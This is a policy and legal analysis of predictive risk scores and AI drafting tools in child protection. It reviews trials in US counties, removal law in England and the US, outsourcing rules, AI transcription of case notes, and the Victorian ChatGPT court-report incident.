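The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which the agency does not control. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score, which is about a ninth of the difference in harm between children who entered foster care during the trial and children who did not.

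If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4.6% of the time, so the result only just passes the usual 5% test. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, which narrowly fails the same test. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, though another trial could well find a smaller effect.

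Teams with the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Investigators found injuries on more of the children whose reports these teams screened in, and the children whose reports the teams screened out had less harm afterwards. Custody, siblings and recent changes come up more often in the notes of the teams' discussions. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left workers more time to think about the new allegation.

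*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records for a random share of cases. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment decreased. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

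Grimon and Mills detected no change in removals, but their result is compatible with a rise like the one in Northampton. Courts removed only about 2% of the children in their trial, too few for the trial to detect even a fairly large effect.

Staff also seem to have seen the scores at different stages. The Colorado teams were deciding whether anyone should visit a family, while the Northampton supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, apparently during investigations, when removal is a much more immediate possibility. A supervisor who sees a score of 20 at that point may look harder for grounds to remove the child.

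It is harder to tell whether the extra placements were good for the children. The fall in later reports is encouraging, but part of it could be because a child in foster care is no longer at home for a neighbour to worry about. Also, if a high score makes placement more likely, the model will look more accurate than it is, and a later version trained on those cases will learn from the effects of the earlier scores.

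Los Angeles County began giving supervisors risk information during investigations in 2021, and recorded fewer repeat reports with no increase in placements, according to a brief from Safe and Stable Futures. The brief describes a pilot, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, so the results are not conclusive.

### How workers treat the score

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of Douglas County staff discussing 207 reports, some of which had a score the staff could see. Workers accepted scores that agreed with their own view and never questioned those scores. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". This is nearly the opposite of what critics of these tools often worry about, which is that busy staff will simply do what the score suggests.

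When a score contradicted their view, workers usually explained it away. In one neglect case, the team screened out a report with a score of 19. One worker reasoned that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school that day.

Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child's case was already open. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case so that somebody would talk to the family.

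Workers knew researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their behaviour may have changed since. But the finding fits the Colorado trial, where high scores did not lead to more investigations either.

It is less clear why the score helped in one Colorado county and hardly mattered in another. Timing may be one reason. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after they had discussed the report and reached a view, while teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills saw it after hearing the allegation but before they deliberated. Teams that have already reached a view may be more inclined to defend it than to reconsider it, though neither study tested this directly. The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial in Douglas County. According to Grimon and Mills, disruption from COVID and the method of random assignment left that trial with too little statistical power to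 detect effects on children's later outcomes, so the score may have done more good there than the transcripts suggest.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States where a technical fault let teams see the risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Teams that saw the score screened in fewer low-risk reports, but it had no effect on their handling of high-risk ones. The changes faded over time, even as more teams used the tool.

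This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial. Morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different reports, and the county lacked reliable records of which sessions were which before it introduced the tool. The full dataset has about 130,000 entries, but the main analysis uses only 6,845.

The county's screen showed a colour as well as a number. The same study found that reports just over the line between orange and red were more likely to be investigated than reports just under it, although their estimated risks were almost identical. Whoever set that line therefore had some influence over which families were investigated.

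An older study from Allegheny, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), found workers more willing to follow the tool. Screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced them. For a time, a technical fault showed screeners some incorrect scores, and they were less likely to follow those. This suggests workers noticed when a score did not fit the family. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected few reports and that most of the incorrect scores were close to the right ones. The episode does not show that screeners would catch a large error or one that affected every family of a certain kind.

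### Racial disparities

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the population is Black. Removing race from the model leaves this pattern in the records. A family that neighbours and teachers report more often will have a longer history, which tends to raise the score.

Yet screeners also treated Black and white families differently before they had the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after it was introduced in August 2016. Beforehand, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterward, that gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, the gap fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, but the statistical evidence for that drop is weaker.

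The gap narrowed most among reports with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate. The county also missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports that were closed by screeners but followed by a foster care placement within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The larger fall for white children suggests that the gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families, and not only because it investigated fewer Black families.

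The study compared two periods, so other changes at the same time may have contributed to the improvement. The overall gap in screening partly returned in later years, although the improvement lasted for the highest scores. Two of the three researchers disclose that they also built the tool.

Critics have emphasised what the tool would do on its own. According to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the tool suggested investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children but less than 21% of those involving white children. They also found that social workers reduced the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that such comparisons are theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

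Both findings can be true because the Carnegie Mellon researchers compared the tool alone with workers who use it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers before and after they had it. Together they suggest that workers with the tool produce smaller disparities than either workers without it or the tool alone. Grimon and Mills reach a similar conclusion in Colorado. In their simulation, screening by score alone led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. Their trial also suggests that the score reduced unnecessary investigations of low-risk Black children, but the trial included only about 170 Black children.

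Disability is a concern as well as race. An Associated Press investigation found that the Allegheny tool might flag parents with disabilities at a higher rate, and this finding led to a US Department of Justice inquiry. Families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so a mother who suspects that her disability benefits or an old psychiatric record counted against her has no practical way to check.

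### Do defaults move the decision to the tool?

Agencies usually screen reports as institutions, so the concern is less about personal powers than about fettering, where staff keep the formal right to decide but the tool settles the result. How likely this is depends on what happens when nobody objects to the tool.

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody objects | What it takes to depart from it |
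|---|---|---|
| Score as information only (Colorado trial) | Nothing, because the team still has to decide | Nothing |
| High-score default (Allegheny) | The county investigates | A supervisor's approval |
| Low-score default (Allegheny) | The screener closes the report | The screener's own decision |
| Low-score closure (Northampton) | The first screener's decision to close the report stands | A supervisor who reads the file without having to |

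Allegheny's high-score default shifts some influence to the tool, because disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. But staff followed the default in only 61% of the reports it covered between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). If that figure rose to 99%, the tool would in effect be choosing which families to investigate, even though the written procedure would be the same. An agency that uses a default should therefore publish how often staff override it.

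A mistaken default to investigate is also easier to correct. In Allegheny, the investigator visits the family without seeing the score and can close the case. But the visit can still harm the family. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reported that after the county adopted a revised model, investigations increased among children under the High Risk Protocol, while the chance that the county then opened a case for services fell by eight percentage points. Other policy changes may explain part of the fall, but more families may have gone through an investigation that didn't lead to a case for services.

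Northampton used its tool differently when officials demonstrated it to the county council, as LehighValleyNews.com reported in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*. The first screener did not see the score. If the screener decided against an investigation, a supervisor ran the file through the tool. A score of 1 to 8 meant that the supervisor did not have to read the file, and the county dropped the matter. (This may not be the arrangement that Baron and colleagues tested.)

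The supervisor was there to catch the screener's mistakes, but for low-scoring files the county now relies on the tool for that. The county argues that a person has already read the report and decided to close it, and the low score supports that decision, so the supervisor's time is better spent on files where the score and the decision conflict. But the score depends on factors such as previous removals and earlier reports, so a family that is new to the county may well score low. If the screener misjudges the first report about a neglected toddler, nobody else may ever read it.

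Even children in the lowest of the tool's five risk bands have about a 1% chance of being placed in care within a year, according to Northampton's director of human services. If that rate held for the files that supervisors skipped, about 10 in every 1,000 children would enter care within a year of a report that only one person had read.

Some researchers would give the score more weight. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that advice alone tends to lose its effect. They suggest that agencies could presume that high-risk reports need an investigation unless the team gives reasons for closing them. The Allegheny results partly support this, since most of the missed cases were ones where the default applied.

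Grimon and Mills are more sceptical of making investigation mandatory above a certain score. Children who scored 20 but were screened out went on to suffer much more harm than average when teams lacked the tool, but only slightly more when teams could see the score. Workers who could see the score were already finding most of the children a mandatory rule would have caught. Grimon and Mills also simulated screening by score alone and found no sign that it would do better than workers who had the score, even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

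Letting a team override the score if they give a reason therefore seems better than a purely advisory score or a fixed rule. Having to give a reason makes the team reconsider before closing a high-risk report, but they can still close it if, for example, an investigator visited last week and found the children safe.

A person should always read the new allegation before closing a report. The legal question is whether this report, about this child, calls for an investigation. A score built from old records cannot answer that, as Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge about their own county's tool. In England, a council that closed reports because of low scores would risk fettering its discretion and ignoring facts it has a duty to consider. Software can sort the queue, summarise a long history and send a closed report to a second reader. It can also help to choose which closed files a supervisor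 reads first, provided that someone checks at least a random sample of the low-scoring ones.

### Federal support for more tools

The US government wants more states to use predictive tools. On 28 May 2026, the Administration for Children and Families announced $6 million in competitive grants for state, territorial and tribal agencies (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). Agencies can spend the money on building models, training staff, consulting communities and evaluating results.

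The announcement relies on the White House's executive order of 13 November 2025, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*. The order calls for predictive analytics to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children and direct federal funds, but it does not mention screening reports. The grants go further, because the agency wants tools to flag high-risk cases and to identify "low-risk families who can be safely diverted" from the system.

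Oregon stopped using a screening algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about racial disparities, so some states may be reluctant to apply. The announcement does not specify who may override a score or whether a person must read a report before the agency closes it. The White House memorandum on high-impact AI does not bind the states, so those that apply will mostly have to decide both matters themselves.

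## Removing a child from home

If an investigation finds a child in danger, someone has to decide whether the child can stay at home. In England, the *Children Act 1989* divides that decision between the local authority, the police and the courts:

| Step | Who decides | Threshold | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries (section 47) | Local authority | Reasonable cause to suspect significant harm | None in the section | If the authority decides not to go to court, it must consider reviewing the case later |
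| Police protection (section 46) | A constable | Reasonable cause to believe that significant harm is otherwise likely | 72 hours | A designated officer inquires into the case |
| Emergency protection order (section 44) | The court | Usually, reasonable cause to believe that significant harm is likely without the order | Eight days, plus one extension of up to seven | The child or a parent can ask the court to end the order, with some exceptions |
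| Care order (section 31) | The court | Actual or likely significant harm, caused by inadequate parental care or by the child being beyond parental control | Can last for the rest of childhood | The court can end the order |

### The steps in England

During its enquiries, the authority must take reasonable steps to see the child unless it is satisfied that it already has enough information. A summary of old records would rarely be enough, because it cannot show how the child is living now. If the parents refuse access, the authority must apply to a court unless it is satisfied that it can protect the child another way.

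A constable who takes a child into police protection must tell the local authority, the parents and the child, if old enough to understand, what has happened and why. The designated officer must then release the child unless there is still reasonable cause to believe that release would lead to significant harm. That officer can also apply for an emergency protection order on the authority's behalf, even if the authority disagrees.

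When a court makes an emergency protection order, it can order a suspected abuser out of the home instead of having the child removed, if someone else there can care for the child and agrees to the exclusion. A model that predicts removal does not show whether excluding the suspected abuser would work.

Nobody can appeal against a court's decision to make or refuse an emergency protection order, so the first hearing matters a great deal. The court may consider any statement in a report that it thinks is relevant, even one that the ordinary rules of evidence would exclude. An AI summary or risk score could therefore probably reach the judge, who would have to decide how much weight to give it.

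Only a local authority or an "authorised person" can apply for a care order. The NSPCC is currently the only authorised person, according to Child Law Advice. Since 15 July 2026, the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* has required English authorities to offer the parents a family meeting before applying, unless the authority considers that this would be against the child's interests. At the meeting, relatives and friends can propose their own plan for the child. Software could search the file for relatives to invite, but the authority has to decide who is suitable.

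### Removal in the United States

American officials generally need a court order to remove a child, except in an emergency. The Ninth Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, allows removal without an order only if officials have reasonable cause, based on what they know at the time, to think the child is about to be seriously physically injured. Even then, they may do only what is reasonably necessary to prevent that injury. The Ninth Circuit (2024) repeated that the injury must be likely to occur in the time it would take to get a warrant.

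This test is narrower than the English one for police protection. A toddler whose development neglect is badly harming might meet the English test without being in danger of physical injury that night.

Ending parental rights permanently requires stronger proof. New York had removed three children from John and Annie Santosky and later asked a court to end the couple's rights. State law required only a "fair preponderance of the evidence", the standard for an ordinary claim for money. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court held by five to four that the Constitution requires at least "clear and convincing evidence".

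The majority treated the standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error. It considered wrongly ending parental rights, which destroys a family unnecessarily, worse than wrongly refusing to end them, which leaves the child in an uneasy temporary arrangement. The Santoskys' case was not clear-cut. The state left their two younger children at home, and its side argued that the couple were unfit to raise the older three but not the younger two.

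### What the thresholds require of a person

A local authority must investigate when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" harm. Read literally, this duty could arise before any employee suspects anything, for example if nobody has read a hospital's warning or opened a software alert. This is an inference from the wording, but a council that runs such software at night would be wise to have someone reading the alerts.

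Police protection depends on what one constable has reason to believe. East Riding's child protection procedure, *Police Protection*, describes the constable as having sole responsibility and needing to judge the situation at the scene. A control room can send the constable to the house but cannot make that judgement remotely.

A court can make a care order only if it is "satisfied" that the statutory grounds exist. In *Santosky*, the US Supreme Court went further and said its standard of proof conveys the "subjective certainty" that a factfinder needs. A model might estimate a 90% chance that a mother will neglect her son again. That figure would describe families with similar records, but the judge has to reach a conclusion about this mother. The estimate may be useful evidence, but a judge who remains unconvinced should not make the order just because the figure is high.

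### Can a constable act on an AI alert alone?

The Children Act does not mention AI alerts, so the answer has to come by inference. Much probably depends on what the alert contains. Imagine that a constable receives one of these two messages about a six-year-old at 2 am:

- **A score:** The child's risk is 19 out of 20, and the system recommends removal.
- **Facts:** A hospital treated the child yesterday for an unexplained fracture. A court has ordered the mother's partner to stay away, and a neighbour has just reported him at the house, shouting at the child.

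The score alone is probably not reasonable cause. Even with a top score, removal can be less likely than not, as in the Colorado trial, and the score does not predict what will happen that night. The second alert provides facts from which to form a belief, so it could well be enough if the constable has no reason to doubt it and no time to check.

A constable can reasonably act on a colleague's account of fresh bruises and a drunken father. But if the colleague says only "take the child", the constable learns little more than from a score alone.

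But a colleague is easier to question than a software alert. The constable can ask who saw the bruises and when, and may know from experience whether the colleague exaggerates. An alert may look convincing even if the software has merged the records of two children with the same name. It should therefore link to the original records and name someone the constable can phone.

American cases support a similar view. A 2018 federal ruling, reprinted by the legal research company Alexi, requires "specific, articulable evidence" of imminent danger. Under a 2011 ruling, also on Alexi, serious allegations that have been investigated and corroborated usually justify removal if the child might suffer more abuse before officials can get a warrant. In the Ninth Circuit's *Moriah Zeigler v. County of San Luis Obispo*, a man called a child abuse hotline to report that a mother was hitting her one-year-old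 son. The court upheld the boy's removal because officials had "ample" information by the time they took him.

The best argument for relying on AI when deciding whether to remove a child is an analogy with relying on a doctor. An emergency doctor in Idaho decided that a baby needed a procedure to save her life, but her mother refused. Willamette Law Online's *Mueller v. City of Boise* (2012) summarises the ruling that a police officer's reasonable belief in imminent danger may rest on a doctor's opinion. An officer might similarly rely on an accurate AI system that had found a dangerous injury on a child's scan. The analogy is weaker for a score based on the family's records, because nobody has examined the child.

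The constable's duty to give reasons is another argument against relying on a score alone, because a parent told only that "the computer rated you 19" would have nothing they could dispute. The designated officer also needs more than the score. If both officers rely on the same alert, the second has not really checked the first's decision, and a mistake in the records could keep the child away from home for three days.

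Kent Police policy is that, wherever possible, a court should decide whether to remove a child. If the child is safe at school until 3 pm, a constable who receives an alert at noon has time to phone the school and the council, and the council can then consider applying to a court.

### What councils may contract out

England's rules on outsourcing children's social care are a useful precedent for AI. The *Children and Young Persons Act 2008* allows a council to arrange for a "body corporate", such as a company, to carry out its functions for children in care and care leavers. The *Children and Young Persons Act 2008 (Relevant Care Functions) (England) Regulations 2014* extended this to most other social services functions for children. The wording seems broad enough to include child protection enquiries and the decision to apply for a care order, although only a court can make the order.

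The rules limit what a council can hand over and to whom:

- The council must keep its functions concerning independent reviewing officers, who review the cases of children in care.
- It can contract out its work as an adoption agency only to a registered adoption society.
- It cannot contract out the power to make these arrangements.
- It must be satisfied that registered social workers will carry out or supervise the work.
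- The law treats the contractor's acts as the council's own, except in criminal proceedings.

The 2014 regulations also bar profit-making bodies from taking on the newly added functions, a restriction that was not in the government's draft. According to the Department for Education's *Consultation on powers to delegate social care functions* (2014), 94% of the 1,315 responses opposed the draft regulations, and the most common objection was to privatisation and profit. A few respondents identified a conflict of interest when an organisation makes decisions about a child and then provides the services that follow.

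People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample, and many of these respondents were social workers whose jobs the change might have affected. The responses are better evidence of professional opposition than of harm from profit-making providers. The providers' conflict of interest is still a serious concern, because a company that earned money from each placement would have a reason to recommend more.

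The restriction also has limits. The Department for Education's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2014) notes that a profit-making company can set up a non-profit subsidiary to do the work. Companies can still sell services that help a council carry out its functions, and the restriction does not cover the older functions for children in care.

None of these rules mentions AI, but three inferences seem reasonable:

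- **Software cannot be the contractor.** The 2008 Act allows arrangements with a body corporate, which a program is not.
- **A company can sell the tool but cannot take over the enquiry.** A profit-making firm may supply software that summarises a family's file. If social workers adopted its recommendation every time, the firm would come close to carrying out the function itself, which the 2014 regulations forbid.
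- **Supervision has to be real.** The reference to work "under the supervision of" registered social workers may leave room for AI to do some of it. But one social worker who approved hundreds of automated assessments a day would hardly be supervising them.

The ban on profit would not clearly stop a firm that runs children's homes from also selling councils an AI tool that recommends removal, because the firm would be supplying a service and the council would still make the decision. Councils should not buy such a tool from a company that gains when children enter care.

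The 2026 Act is more specific about who should support child protection enquiries. It provides for teams that include at least one social worker, one health professional, one person with experience in education, and one constable or other police employee. Forbes Solicitors' *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) describes a proposal for the teams to lead enquiries. The detailed regulations should take effect in 2027, according to the Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection* (2026). Software could help such a team but could not fill any of the four required roles.

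### AI tools for case reading and placement

In *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, Wilkins and Benett (2025) tested whether AI can read a report and predict what will happen to the child. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 twelve anonymised referrals from an English local authority, asked it how likely various outcomes were, including emergency removal, and compared its answers with those of 581 social workers.

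The study used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5. ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best social worker scored 0.22, far better than ChatGPT, and the worst scored 1.55.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and a current model might do much better. But many of the questions asked what the authority would do, such as whether it would hold a meeting or make a child protection plan. A model that predicted those decisions perfectly would repeat any mistakes the authority made. The study also used only twelve cases, all from one authority, and did not test whether social workers made better decisions with ChatGPT's help.

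A safer use for software that reads case files is to find evidence. It could put a thousand pages of notes in date order, or flag where two doctors disagree about an injury. A social worker can check either result against the file, which is much harder to do with a prediction.

Other tools inform decisions made after removal. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports an eight-month study of an agency in the American Midwest that served about 1,300 children. Its staff used four algorithms every day, for matters including foster children's trauma care, the stability of their placements and their risk of sex trafficking. The paper concludes that such tools should support workers' discretion, not replace it, and that relying on them too heavily could weaken it.

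Placement matching, which the White House's 2025 order also encourages, is more than an administrative task, because a court may never review the match. In England, the court hearing a care case must consider only certain parts of the council's care plan, such as whether the child should live with relatives, be adopted or stay in long-term care. It does not have to examine most of the rest, which probably includes the choice between two suitable foster homes. According to The Transparency Project, the council is "in the driving seat" for decisions about the child once the court has made a care order.

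A poor match may therefore never come before a judge. Software can reasonably list the carers who have a free room near the child's school, but a social worker who has met the child should choose between them. The software might rank a home first without showing that the child is terrified of the carer's dog, or that living there would separate her from her brother.

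## Case records, court reports and testimony

A judge in a care case sees very little of the family directly and learns most of the facts from documents that social workers write. AI tools can now draft nearly all of these documents. Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "I haven't had a drink since my dad's funeral in March." Her words go into the case record and, months later, into a report for the court. If she disputes the report, the social worker may have to give evidence about what the mother said. A tool that summarised her words as "mother drinking since her father's funeral" would turn them into an admission, and the mistake could reach the judge unless someone compared the summary with the conversation.

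### Transcription tools in social work

AI transcription tools record a conversation, transcribe it and use a language model to write it up as a case note or an assessment. The social worker should correct the draft before saving it. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists several tools that British public bodies use, including Beam's Magic Notes and Minute, a government tool for local authorities. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. According to the campaign group CARE (2026), the institute found that 85 local authorities were using such tools in social care.

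For a study published in February 2026, the institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities across England and Scotland (design described by the advice organisation CASCAIDr, 2026). The social workers said they spent less time on paperwork, had a better work-life balance and found it easier to build relationships with the people they visited (summarised in Information for Practice: *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, 2026). A social worker who isn't taking notes can watch how a toddler reacts when his father comes in.

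But the tools also made mistakes. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing statements that have no basis in the recording. According to CARE, some official records contained false warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts. In child protection, a mistake like that could stay in a parent's file for years. A social worker who later reads that a father talked about killing himself has no obvious reason to doubt it, and may well treat him as a danger to his children.

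The interviews show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that social workers differed widely in how accurate they thought the tools were. The councils' own evaluations prioritised efficiency over the effects on people. That is understandable, because a council can easily count the hours its staff save, whereas to count errors someone has to compare a sample of recordings with their summaries.

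The study also found disagreement about who is responsible for checking. In practice, social workers carry full responsibility for what the tools write, often without much training. It seems fair to hold them responsible for the notes they approve, since nobody else from the council was present. But only the council can see patterns across hundreds of records, such as a tool that keeps mishearing a regional accent or regularly softens "he screamed at me" to "he expressed frustration". The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), notes that care organisations are not fully assessing or reducing these risks.

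Omissions in a draft case note are harder to catch than false statements. A social worker who reads "mother drinking since the funeral" may remember that the mother said the opposite. But if the draft leaves out the mother's remark that her sister takes the boy to school, nothing on the page reminds the social worker of it. The best time to check the draft is the same day, before the social worker starts to confuse the visit with later ones.

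If the dispute arises months later, the recording is the only reliable check. Councils therefore have a reason to keep it until any court case has ended, but this means storing hours of private conversation from people's homes, which some will dislike. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, sorted their attitudes to automated note-taking into four types, from "enthusiasts" to the "resistant". A parent under investigation may feel less free to refuse than a carer answering a survey, because refusing could look like having something to hide.

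### AI summaries of barring referrals

A social worker can at least compare an AI summary with what they remember. Staff at the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now use AI summaries too, but they cannot make that comparison because they were not present.

Employers refer someone to the service when they believe that person has harmed a child or might do so. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes extensively from the government's transparency record for the AI tool, which was published in October. The tool summarises the evidence in each referral that arrives through the online portal, citing the original document for every point. The summary is already attached when the caseworker first opens the case. One model writes the text, another captions images and a third searches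 for relevant passages.

The tool is used at triage, the first look at a case. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per working day. According to the record, they still review the evidence and make every decision. The Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS barring referral guidance* likewise states that caseworkers decide whom to bar.

Before using the tool on live cases, the service tested it on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. The tool is still in "public beta", meaning staff use it on real cases while development continues, but the service has not published a figure for how often the summaries are right.

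The service recognises that the summaries might contain errors or leave things out, and that caseworkers might rely on them too heavily. Its safeguards are training, mandatory review of the source documents and sampling by managers. Automated checks also test whether each statement follows from the retrieved passages. Illingworth points out that these checks do not test whether the search retrieved the right passages. If the search missed page 43, where a second child describes the same teaching assistant, the summary could still pass every automated check, and every citation would work.

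That omission would matter more than a false accusation in the summary. Before barring anyone, the service must send them the information it is relying on and give them eight weeks to respond, so a teaching assistant has a good chance of correcting an invented allegation. But if the caseworker closes the case at triage, nobody has a similar chance to point out the missing page. Northampton County's rule for low-scoring reports has the same problem.

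Illingworth concludes that this technology should not be used to decide whether someone is safe around children. That goes further than the evidence supports, because a summary with citations can help a caseworker find information in a long file. The workload also seems light enough for people to read the documents. A caseworker who handles four cases in an eight-hour day and does nothing else has about two hours for each.

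The service could check whether caseworkers actually read the documents by logging which ones they open before closing a case. It could also have some caseworkers triage a random sample of files without the summary. If they close different cases from the caseworkers who see the summary, the summary is influencing decisions, and a senior caseworker could judge which group was right.

### The Victorian court report

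In a court report, a child protection worker goes beyond summarising the facts and explains to a judge what they mean for the child. In about September 2023, a worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write one. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

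The parents of a young child faced charges for sexual offences, though not against that child. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing judged the child to be at risk and went to the Children's Court within days. The court made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. The worker's report was part of the department's application for a final order on where the child would live in the long term.

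The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later presented the same doll as a strength of the parents, because they had supported the child's development by providing "age-appropriate toys". It also called the parents' behaviour "alleged misconduct" and credited them with care and support.

A team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed the strange language and the inadequate assessment of risk. The lawyer suspected that someone had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, submitted a replacement and told the people affected. Neither the department nor the court made a different decision because of the faulty version.

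The error in the doll passage was treating the doll as evidence of good parenting. It was not a hallucination in the usual sense, because the child did have a doll and the report mentioned what the father did with it. Someone who checked each factual statement against the file might therefore have accepted the passage. To catch the error, a reader had to ask whether the conclusion made sense for this child, a job the worker had passed to the software.

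The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, but denied entering any personal information. OVIC did not believe the denial. The suspicious passages were full of names, colleagues had seen the worker enter clients' names while demonstrating the tool, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and put it back afterwards. OVIC found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had disclosed the family's details to OpenAI. Nobody could confirm this, because an employer can see that an employee visited ChatGPT but not what they typed.

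#### How far it had spread

Colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, possibly longer. The department reviewed all 796 cases the work unit had handled in a year and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT for court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. The signs included American spelling, nonsensical references and glowing descriptions of parents, such as a mother's "unwavering dedication".

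That figure is uncertain because the unit had wider problems with the quality of its work, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from software or from a careless person. The reviewers would also have missed any AI text that read like a normal report. The department concluded that none of the other documents distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the first, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine of them.

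Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13% of its workforce, visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The visits alone don't show how many of them entered case files. When the department emailed them to ask what they had used it for, only ten replied, and their answers included translation and writing an Outlook macro. The department called the court report an isolated incident, but it had little basis for saying so, given the 100 suspicious cases and almost no information about what the other visitors had typed.

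#### The ban and what came after it

OVIC found serious breaches of two privacy principles, on the accuracy and security of personal information. The department had general policies on technology and privacy but had given ordinary staff no training or rules on AI. In October 2023 it issued guidance to warn staff against entering case details, but OVIC thought child protection was too risky to leave to guidance that staff might not read.

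In September 2024, OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools in their work. The department also had to prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, look out for new AI text tools and block 15 named ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These technical measures had to be in place from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026, and failing to comply would have been an offence. The department could apply to lift them early if it had strong evidence of better safeguards.

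The two-year blocking period is now over, and it is unclear whether the department still blocks the tools. The notice gives no end date for the instruction to staff, so the end of the blocking period does not by itself allow them to use ChatGPT.

OVIC's current guidance, *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), was issued in June and covers tools that run inside an agency's own secure systems. OVIC warns that some high-risk functions or units may be unsuitable for generative AI, but it does not ban the tools from child protection. It also asks agencies to be careful when they use AI at an early stage of a decision, such as summarising evidence, if this significantly influences the result. An agency can't simply blame the AI when something goes wrong.

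The guidance includes an invented case that resembles the doll report. A woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department and asks for $20,000 in compensation. An officer uses an AI tool to cut the complaint to two pages. The summary understates the harm she described, but the officer sends only that to the department, which offers $1,000 because the matter looks trivial.

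A secure tool would have kept the Victorian family's details away from OpenAI, but it could have made the same mistake about the doll. The department acknowledged in its reply to OVIC that even an approved tool is a significant risk if staff don't check its output properly.

Today's models are far better than the ChatGPT of 2023 and would probably not describe that doll as a strength. OVIC said the position might change as the technology improved. But the lawyer caught the report because it read oddly, and better models remove that warning sign. Two people had already read the doll passage without objecting, and a fluent report that gave a mother's relapse slightly too little weight would be much harder to spot.

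Pressure to use these tools is also growing. In late 2025, the Victorian government announced plans to increase the use of AI across its agencies (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, *Using artificial intelligence in the public sector*). The state's 2026–27 budget funds the design of a new case management system for child protection (iTnews, *Vic gov invests $106m in communities and families IT transformation*). If that system is to include AI drafting, the design stage is the time to require that each statement in a court report link to its source.

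### Why a witness has to be a person

If the mother disputes the report's account of her drinking, somebody may have to give evidence about the conversation. Courts in England, the United States and Australia have broadly similar rules for witnesses. Witnesses swear or affirm to tell the truth, and in general may describe only what they personally saw or heard, unless they are experts giving an opinion. The other side can cross-examine them, and they can go to prison for perjury if they deliberately lie.

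In England, the Children Act 1989 lets a court hear a child who does not understand the oath, as long as the child understands the duty to speak the truth and understands enough overall for the evidence to be worth hearing. So the law can do without the oath, but it still requires a witness who understands that duty. Nobody could punish a program for breaking an oath, even though it could print the words.

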